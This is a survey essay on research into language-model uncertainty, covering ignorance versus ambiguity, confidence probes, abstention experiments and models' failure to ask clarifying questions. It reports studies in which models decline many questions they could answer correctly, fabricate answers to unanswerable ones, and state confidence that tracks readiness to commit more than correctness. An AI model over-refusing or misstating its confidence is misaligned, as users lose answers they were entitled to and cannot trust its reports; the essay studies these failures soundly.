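The last column is the probability of getting A twice, minus the 0.25 that probability would be if the answers were independent. To see why this difference measures ignorance, let p be the true probability of A for a question. Among questions the model can't tell apart, the right forecast for A is the average of p, and the right forecast for A twice is the average of p². The average of p² minus the square of the average of p is the variance of p, which is zero when the model's forecast is right for every question in the group.

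Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who copies from a neighbour. Seeing one answer helps the model predict the next only if it lacked some knowledge, so the size of the improvement measures the gap. They prove that a model calibrated on pairs of answers also gives the correct variance. They also score confidence in an answer by dividing its probability before the model sees it by its probability afterwards. In the table, this score is 1 for independent answers and 0.5 for a fixed but unknown answer.

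They tested the method by training a small transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each paired with two randomly chosen true statements about the digit. The statements varied in wording and content, so a statement could have a low probability either because the model didn't know the digit or because there were many ways to reply. Early digits appeared more often in training, and the model never learned the 2,506th. For that digit, the statement that it is even had a confidence of 0.53, and the statement that it is spelled "seven" had 0.09, both close to the odds of a blind guess (0.5 and 0.1). Other estimates were less accurate. "Sure, that's six" had a confidence of 0.25, and some malformed statements had scores of 10,000 or more, although a calibrated model's scores would never exceed 1.

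The model in this experiment was trained with the ordinary log loss and wrote one token at a time. It differed from most language models in its training data, which gave two independent answers to each context. Ordinary text seldom does this. An article may name a lake's country twice, but the same author wrote both sentences, so if the first is wrong, the second probably is too. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers for later training, for example by asking two experts each question.

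When a question is ambiguous, the result depends on how the pairs of answers are collected. If the two answers about the US Open go to two users, one may be about tennis and the other about golf, which would make the pair look like independent variation. If two experts answer the same user and both know which event the user meant, their answers will agree, and the pair will look like a fixed fact that the model doesn't know.

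Another of Johnson and colleagues' experiments took the second approach. A model learned to imitate experts crossing a grid that contained a frozen lake with an unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Both routes in each training pair avoided the same patch. When the patch was hidden, the researchers could use the confidence score to reject every route across the lake and keep the ones around it. The method treated information missing from the input as a gap in the model's knowledge, which is how an assistant would need to treat a user's unstated meaning.

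### Using a larger model to label the doubt

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to distinguish ignorance from variation in models that had never been trained on pairs of answers. They used a larger model in place of a second answer. If a small model is unsure of the next token and a much larger one is almost certain, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, the text itself is probably unpredictable.

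Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. The low probability is a warning sign, because only one country is right (Sweden). If the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%, the low probability is no cause for concern, because "landscapes" or "cities" would have done just as well.

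The main small model was a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 30 and 65 billion. The text came from Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorised it. The researchers selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict whether the larger model's entropy was near zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. They balanced the two groups and matched them by the preceding token, because some tokens, such as full stops, usually make the next word hard to predict.

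The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30-billion-parameter model as the reference and 0.93 with the 65-billion one. The small model's entropy alone reached only 0.54. Without further training, the probes for the 30-billion model scored 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. This transfer suggests that the probes had learned more than which Wikipedia phrases precede a name or a date.

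These results are for base models, so next-token training alone produced activations that carry this information. But the high scores depend on leaving out the intermediate cases. When the researchers included them, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference model fell from about 85% to about 75%. Ahdritz and colleagues also report that on realistic text, where the two groups aren't balanced, the probes still miss too many cases of ignorance for practical use. The labeling method also introduces errors, because it counts any gap in knowledge that the larger model shares as natural variation.

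Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model and resembles the pairs argument. They take one of the small model's own guesses, such as "Norway" for the country where Vänern is located, and place the completed sentence before the original prompt as if it came from a separate document. If the model has learned that only one country can be right but not which, it should copy the hint, even a wrong one. After "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", where several endings are possible, it should still give probability to the others. This method distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, against about 0.55 for entropy. It failed in the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint regardless of the sentence.

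None of this singles out ambiguity. A larger model would be just as unsure who won the US Open, so the labels would group that question with "Sweden has beautiful".

### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to measure ambiguity separately. A model can be unsure of an answer for many reasons, so their method, INTENT-SIM, measures the entropy of the user's possible intentions instead. Their example is also "Who won the US Open?", which a model answers with Novak Djokovic although the user wanted the women's singles champion, Coco Gauff.

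The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing. In Zhang and Choi's example, the question was "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", and the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. 80% of the simulated replies chose awards won and 20% chose nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If every reply had been the same, the entropy would have been zero, even if the model knew little about Grammys.

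Zhang and Choi scored the method on how well it identified wrong answers that clarification would improve. This is narrower than detecting ambiguity. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does, so asking which Boston is meant would waste the user's time. The table compares INTENT-SIM with the entropy of the model's sampled answers. In the inference task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

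| Task | Model | AUROC, entropy of answers | AUROC, INTENT-SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-3 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| Questions | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.501 |
| Questions | Llama 2 13B | 0.552 | 0.570 |
| Inference | Llama 2 7B | 0.467 | 0.531 |
| Inference | Llama 2 13B | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.531 | 0.512 |

INTENT-SIM did better in four of the six settings, but most of its scores were close to chance. With GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of questions that it ranked highest gave 49% of the benefit of clarifying all of them, compared with 30% for questions chosen at random. Ranking the questions by the entropy of their answers did equally well.

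Clarification often doesn't help, which is part of the difficulty. GPT-3 answered 51.8% of the questions correctly without any clarification and 61.8% when it received one for every question, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong. The models are also several generations old, and a current one might simulate users much better. But this method can still miss an ambiguity when the model has a gap in its knowledge, because if the model doesn't know that golf has a US Open, none of its simulated users will ask about golf.

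### Are two kinds of uncertainty enough?

Zhang and Choi treat ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty and look for questions where it is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division doesn't suit a system that can talk to its user. When a user asks an assistant "Who won the US Open?", the question doesn't specify the sport, so the uncertainty seems irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the assistant can ask which sport the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If it decides not to ask, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt a conclusion that the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached in 2009, that whether an uncertainty is classed as aleatoric or epistemic depends on whether someone intends to reduce it.

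Kirchhof and colleagues also find that researchers disagree about what the terms mean. Suppose a model has established that the digit of pi is certainly odd or certainly even, but not which. One definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which makes it as large as it can be here. Another measures it by how many possibilities remain, so with only two left it is close to its minimum. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. They cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

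They propose a further category, underspecification, for cases where the user has left out the task or a necessary detail. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may need to say which country they mean.

The objection to the labels is convincing, and the pairs argument supports the same conclusion, since an ambiguous question looks like variation or like ignorance depending on whether both answers serve the same user. But the underlying cases still differ. A search would settle the digit of pi but wouldn't reveal which US Open the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the two terms remain useful during training, for instance when choosing which data to collect next. For an assistant, it seems more useful to classify doubts by what would resolve them.

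### Locating the source of the doubt

*Why Don't You Know?* takes this practical approach. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one so vague that no reading was more likely than another. They then used five assistants to test 16 ways of measuring uncertainty from a model's output. They scored each measure by how well it ranked bad answers as more uncertain than good ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as good.

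On average, every uncertainty measure did best when the model's lack of knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. The strongest measure, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning between sampled answers, scored 0.64 on questions with one right answer, 0.39 on questions with several, and 0.43 on a mixture of precise and vague questions.

The two declines had opposite causes. When a question had several right answers, the models spread their probability over them, which the measures wrongly counted as ignorance. When a question was vague, the models usually settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so the measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The even split between tennis and golf is therefore a best case, because in practice an assistant may name the same tennis champion every time, and its answers then show no sign of the ambiguity.

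Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measure three sources of uncertainty separately. They reword the prompt to measure ambiguity, compare five slightly retrained copies of the model to measure gaps in knowledge, and sample repeatedly to measure randomness in the choice of tokens. The rewordings are meant to keep the prompt's meaning, so they tend to keep its ambiguity too. Changing "Who won the US Open?" to "Who was the winner of the US Open?" still leaves the sport unclear, and a model that answered both with the same tennis player would appear to face no ambiguity. The measure of knowledge gaps predicted wrong answers to trivia questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The five copies probably shared most of their gaps, since they all came from the same model and the same extra training data.

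A model's activations can contain information about ambiguity that its answers don't. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise ambiguous questions, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to dyslexia or an anagram. On AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that people had labelled as ambiguous or not, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with about 0.54 for measures based on the model's output.

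The classifiers lost their advantage on a set of trivia questions, where they scored 0.54 to 0.56, about the same as the output measures. On a small set of questions with conflicting evidence, they scored 0.49 to 0.60. The trivia labels came from another language model, which may have made them less reliable. The AmbigQA classifiers may also have partly learned how vague search queries tend to be worded. The evidence for a general internal signal of ambiguity is therefore much weaker than Ahdritz and colleagues' evidence for a signal of ignorance.

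In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for separate signals of different kinds of doubt in models that write out their reasoning. They collected words for four kinds of doubt (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and doubt in general) and words for the matching kinds of certainty. They averaged how each layer's activations affect the model's output, and used this average to find the internal direction that makes each word more likely. For each kind of doubt, they then subtracted the certainty directions from the doubt directions to get a single direction, which they could read at every token of the reasoning.

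A preliminary check supports the four categories. Braun and colleagues compared activations on pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of doubt but didn't name it. The difference for ambiguity made words such as "ambiguous" more likely, and the difference for missing information favoured "cannot" and "unable". Steering a model along the four directions could also make it hesitate over simple questions. However, the method forces the final directions to be at right angles to one another, which partly explains why they are separate. The benchmarks test how well a single score, combining all four directions with entropy, predicts wrong answers. Good results don't require the ambiguity direction to respond to the question about the US Open and not to the one about pi.

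## Do models use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer?

Signs of doubt in a model's activations help a user only if they change what the model does. The simplest test is to ask the model questions with known answers and let it decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran this test in four phases at Google DeepMind and concluded that models act on their confidence (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). Other results from the same year, some by the same lead author, make it less clear what that confidence measures.

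### Giving a model a way out

The researchers turned 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose an option, and it was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option, corrected with a temperature fitted on other questions. GPT-4o could not decline to answer in this phase, so the measure could not simply reflect a decision to decline.

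The second phase added a fifth option for declining and a warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so it was right on 69.1% of those it answered.

That is a gain of about five percentage points from declining more than half of the questions. If GPT-4o would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. It could have chosen better by using its confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If its confidence was as informative here, declining the 566 questions with the lowest confidence would have left an accuracy of at least 81% on the rest.

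GPT-4o's refusals did follow its confidence to some extent. For a question of average difficulty, the curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted is roughly

probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^((confidence − 77)/20))

with confidence in per cent. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. The curve gives a 73% chance of declining at 57% confidence and a 27% chance at 97%, so the threshold is the middle of a gentle slope and not a cut-off. It describes the model's behaviour on a scale that the researchers constructed, and nobody found the number 77 inside the network.

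A model might also decline because a question looks hard or concerns an obscure topic, whatever its confidence in a particular answer. To check this, the researchers measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. They also measured how closely Wikipedia summaries matched each question, and reduced a numerical description of its wording and subject to ten numbers. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these measures. However, the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full descriptions, so the analysis could have missed a surface cue. Confidence alone also left most of the variation in refusals unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

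Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model showed the same pattern, although the four models' refusal rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions, too few to analyse. It may have had similar information about its confidence but a policy of almost always answering.

### Steering confidence and setting thresholds

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it had only a slight preference. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "high confidence" vector, which they added or subtracted while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and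 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 53.7% with the strongest push towards high confidence, when it attempted many more.

A mediation analysis then estimated how the steering worked. It might have changed Gemma's confidence, by moving probability from the option of declining to one of the answers. Or it might have changed Gemma's policy, so that the model declined more or less often at the same confidence. One unit of steering moved the balance of probability towards an answer by 0.11, and each unit of that balance lowered the log-odds of declining by 5.15. Before rounding, the product is a reduction of 0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of 0.82. The same calculation attributed 26.2% to a change in policy. (The parts need not add up exactly, because log-odds are not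 a linear scale.)

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers built the vector from the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of declining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined whenever the gap fell below zero. A vector that increases the gap will reduce refusals almost by definition, and a mediator based on the same gap will account for much of the reduction. The experiment does show that a direction derived from 50 questions also works on new ones and has the most effect in the middle layers, well before the output, but it doesn't establish that steering changed an assessment of whether the answer was right.

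The fourth phase changed the instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to ask for the advice of an "oracle" model, with T running from 0 to 100. Refusals rose with T, and the threshold and the confidence from the first phase had about equal influence. But GPT-4o did not apply the rule literally. It was equally likely to answer or decline when

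T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would keep answering until T reached 80%.

The same prompt didn't work with Gemma, which declined less than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most refusals at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, confidence again predicted which questions Gemma declined. This shows that Gemma can use a threshold, but not that it ordinarily does. It also fits Moon's finding that the wording of an instruction to abstain can matter far more than the threshold it contains.

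Kalai and colleagues had stated a confidence threshold for answering. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead stated a penalty for errors, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On very hard questions, ten models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. At penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's decisions matched what its stated confidence called for. Telling models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

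The researchers then applied the rule themselves, declining a question whenever the model's stated confidence was too low. This improved every model's score, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the penalty. But no model scored above zero, the score for declining every question. The stated confidence was good enough to prevent many losses but still too high overall.

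GPT-4o may have responded differently to thresholds because its task was different. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out a threshold from a penalty, while GPT-4o received one directly. Models may also be more likely to ask an oracle for advice than to give no answer.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Most users never see token probabilities, so they must rely on the confidence a model states in words. The four models in the abstention study also rated how likely their answers were to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. Yet in every model, each measure helped predict refusals even after accounting for the other.

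A model might work out a confidence rating only when someone asks for it, or it might assess its answer while writing it and use that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities, mainly with trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The activations at the line break could not depend on the request, which came later, so if they contained an assessment of the answer, Gemma had made it without being asked.

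Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Steering at the final colon worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests the information passes from the line break to the colon.

The researchers next overwrote the representation of the answer with an average from other questions, which reduced Gemma's rating to the lowest step. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone reversed part of the drop. They also replaced the line-break activations for questions with high ratings with those from questions with low ratings, which lowered Gemma's ratings, and the reverse swap raised them. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused much less change, so the activations at the line break carry some information about confidence and not just the content of the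 answer.

Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. Together with the steering and swapping, this is good evidence that Gemma assesses an answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The information may also take other routes. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them.

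The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, did not change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues therefore favour what psychologists call a second-order account, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. In a first-order account, confidence would be read from the same evidence that selected the answer.

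A richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. A probe that can use thousands of activations has an advantage over six summary measures. The probe was also predicting Gemma's rating, so anything that influenced the rating would help it, even if it had no bearing on whether the answer was right. On these questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than Gemma's ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

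A smaller model's confidence ratings reflected far less of its internal information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated nearly maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while probes of its activations had AUROCs of up to 0.837.

Cacioli tried to repair this by training the model to state how often its sampled answers to a question had been right. The planned version failed because it kept only questions the model usually got right, so it contained hardly any examples of low confidence. Adding the other questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The improvement comes from an unplanned follow-up on a single small model, but it suggests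 that the model had the information and had not learned to report it.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what a model's stated confidence measures. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence in the answer. In a separate step, it received its answer again and had to either send it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". If the rating were purely an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

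In four models that answered without written reasoning, confidence ratings given in words were better at predicting whether the model would answer than whether its answer was correct, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The median difference was 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities and 0.16 for ratings from four reasoning models.

This difference alone would not prove much, because it could also arise if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness and the model declined whenever the rating was below 60%. The rating would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Part of a model's stated confidence thus seems to reflect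 how ready it is to commit to an answer and to carry no information about whether the answer is right.

Probes of Gemma 4 31B found the same imbalance. Just after the model had answered, and before any mention of declining, a probe predicted its later decision to stand by the answer or decline with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. The decision is easier to predict because the same network makes it, whereas correctness depends on facts the network may never have learned. Even so, 0.94 means that Gemma's readiness to stand by its answer was largely settled before declining was mentioned. At the end of the question, before Gemma had written an answer, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68.

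A steering experiment supports a causal link between a model's confidence and whether it answers. Kumaran found the direction in Gemma's activations associated with high confidence ratings, then removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it decline to answer more often.

These results suggest a different interpretation of the two earlier studies. Stated confidence may predict refusals independently of token probabilities because it partly measures a disposition to refuse. Some of the extra information stored at the line break may also be the model's readiness to commit to an answer. If so, a model's stated confidence of 90% would partly reflect the chance that its answer is right and partly how firmly it will stick to that answer.

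### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Models sometimes answer even when their activations indicate that they should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first token of each reply, they compared the scores of the highest-scoring token that could begin a refusal and the highest-scoring other token. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

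The researchers traced the decision whether to answer to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. Components that made answering more likely tended to act in earlier layers, and those that made declining more likely tended to act in later ones. The researchers conclude that the later components' effect is often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that has already built up.

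Some of their results don't fit that explanation well. Strengthening the components that favoured declining reduced unsupported answers by about ten percentage points but increased unnecessary refusals by almost as much, so the models became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should decline. Removing the components that supposedly favoured answering mostly turned refusals into answers, whereas it should have produced more refusals if the two sets of components simply competed.

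There is better evidence that the models did not use all the information they had. A small classifier given the same components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models, and cut unnecessary refusals from 32% to 13%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and its advantage shrank to about 7 points on two other collections of questions, where it received no further training.

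Base models can have the same gap between internal information and behaviour, so post-training can't be its only cause. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) gave base models from the Pythia family unfinished statements such as "Allan Peiper was born in". Peiper is a cyclist born in Victoria, Australia. In other prompts, they replaced the real person with an invented one whose name sounded similar. Someone who didn't recognise a name could retreat to a vaguer ending, such as "his hometown". The researchers connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as is useful but only what they have grounds to believe.

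In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes distinguished real from invented names with AUROCs above 0.9. Other probes could predict whether the model was about to name something specific or stay general. But the two signals weren't connected as they would be in a cautious speaker, and the models usually gave a specific place even for people who didn't exist. Among ready-made completions, the larger models assigned a higher probability to a specific wrong one than to a general right one, while the smallest models favored the general wording.

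The probes show that a model registers whether a name is familiar, but it can recognize a name without knowing where the person was born. Next-token training also rewards naming a specific place, even for an obscure person, because a place name usually follows "was born in". It rewards writing a date for an unknown birthday in the same way. Models therefore have to learn mainly from post-training to give a vaguer answer when a name is unfamiliar.

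A model that writes out its reasoning may not act on its doubts. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about images and video, including some questions that have no answer. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 17% to 24% of their written reasoning. A Gemini Flash model declined more of the unanswerable questions when it reasoned. But the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL often dismissed its doubts, and it made up answers more often than the non-reasoning version.

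### One inserted sentence

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested how reasoning models respond to statements of confidence or doubt that they did not write. They let a model reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model could then keep thinking before it answered or called a tool, such as a search. Everything before the added sentence was the same in both cases, so any difference in tool use came from that sentence.

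Nine open models, tested on two sets of questions, called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. But the changes weren't well targeted. A change was appropriate if the model started using the tool on a question it had failed alone, or stopped using it on one it had answered correctly. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, about 2 points better than changing the same number of decisions at random.

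This resembles the way GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it is a warning about systems that rely on a model's written doubts. It is weaker evidence about the models' own confidence, because the researchers inserted the same sentence whether or not it was true, and a model that always obeyed it would do no better than chance on their measure of targeting. Without the sentence, the models used the tool more often on questions they couldn't answer alone than on those they could, by a median of 5.6 points. Their own decisions therefore contained some information about their ability, and inserting the sentence did little to improve their targeting.

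### What counts as access to one's own uncertainty?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because these studies use different definitions of self-knowledge. The abstention study requires only that a confidence signal formed before the model can decline influences whether it later declines. The signal needn't be accurate or well used. GPT-4o could pass this test while declining hundreds of questions it would have answered correctly, and even though other models ignore a stated penalty.

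The verbal-confidence study looks for evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately and later reports that evaluation. Kumaran's study of commitment examines what that report reflects. If ratings partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by an answer, it may be reporting something real about its own dispositions while giving the user a poor estimate of whether it is right. In the results on unanswerable questions and invented names, an outside observer can extract information from the activations that the model itself may use badly or not at all.

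Saxena and Upadhyay apply a stricter standard from a 2025 paper by Song and colleagues, under which introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model must draw on information about itself that others don't have. A sentence inserted into the model's reasoning can't provide evidence of such access, because the experimenter supplied it. It does have privileged influence, since a few words there can change the model's next action.

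One test of privileged access would be whether a model predicts its own errors better than another equally capable model that sees the same questions and answers. If both did equally well, the first model's confidence might only reflect how hard the questions look. The abstention study offers partial evidence, because GPT-4o's confidence in a particular answer predicted its refusals much better than the question's general difficulty did. But that comparison doesn't test how well the model predicts its errors.

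A model's refusals are useful to users if it declines the questions it would have got wrong, even if it judges its chances purely from a question's topic and has no privileged access to its own states. Current evidence suggests that models partly meet this standard. Confidence affects the decision to answer in several models, but they don't use much of the available information about likely errors.

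## Why do models notice ambiguity but seldom ask about it?

Declining to answer an ambiguous request avoids a wrong answer but doesn't clarify what the user meant. To ask for clarification, a model has to detect that the request has more than one reading and then write a question instead of an answer. Su and Cardie (2026) tested these two steps separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

### Recognising ambiguity when told to look for it

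Su and Cardie drew 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries with human labels for ambiguity. In one condition, ten models received a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question met it. In the other, the models answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. The table gives the results for six of the models.

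| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

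Eight of the ten models flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they had to answer, none responded with a clarifying question to more than 5% of them, and GPT-4.1 did so for only two of the 575. The models also very rarely refused to answer. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it when they answer.

The evidence that models notice ambiguity is weaker than it first looks, because most of them also flagged a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average accuracy of 62% across the two kinds of question, where guessing would give 50%. Some questions labelled clear may in fact be ambiguous, since annotators can miss a second reading. But GPT-4.1 also flagged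 52% of the questions that people had rewritten to remove an ambiguity.

A model that asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question as ambiguous would be tiresome to use. If one in ten of a user's questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 following this rule would ask more than half the time, at the rates in the table, and only about one in seven of those requests would concern an ambiguous question. It is therefore reasonable for models to ask less often, but this hardly explains a rate as low as 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked rarely but selectively, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about clear questions as often as ambiguous ones.

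Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o flagged fell from 80% to 62%. A passage often answers one reading of a question, which may make the question seem unambiguous. If so, an assistant that searches the web before it replies could be less likely to notice that the user meant something else.

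Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. The models are also several generations old.

### A puzzle with look-alike pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested newer models on a task where asking is natural. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI partner which pieces to place. The partner sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern, so a description such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them. The researchers took turns from recorded games, labelled the piece the person meant, and measured each model's confidence in the piece it chose.

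GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 53% of 554 placements, but it gave the token that named its chosen piece an average probability of 97%, so its expected calibration error was 0.44. When the researchers separately asked it to state a probability for every available piece, it gave its chosen piece 55% on average, and the calibration error was 0.15. But the stated probabilities separated right choices from wrong ones no better than the token probabilities did (AUROC 0.65 versus 0.64). Applying a temperature of 16.5 to the token probabilities reduced their calibration error to 0.16, which fits Moon's finding that post-training mostly distorts the scale of a model's confidence.

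The model's stated uncertainty reflected vague wording much better than it reflected look-alike pieces. As the researchers rewrote instructions from over-detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated beliefs rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. (Complete ignorance about 24 pieces would be 4.6 bits.) When the board contained look-alikes of the right piece instead of distinct pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed. Often the model gave its highest probability to a look-alike instead of the right piece, with almost as much confidence.

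In those cases the model had no doubt to express. *Why Don't You Know?* similarly found that assistants given vague questions usually settled on one reading and repeated it. A model can therefore fail to ask because it hasn't noticed the ambiguity, particularly when the words seem precise and the ambiguity comes from the situation.

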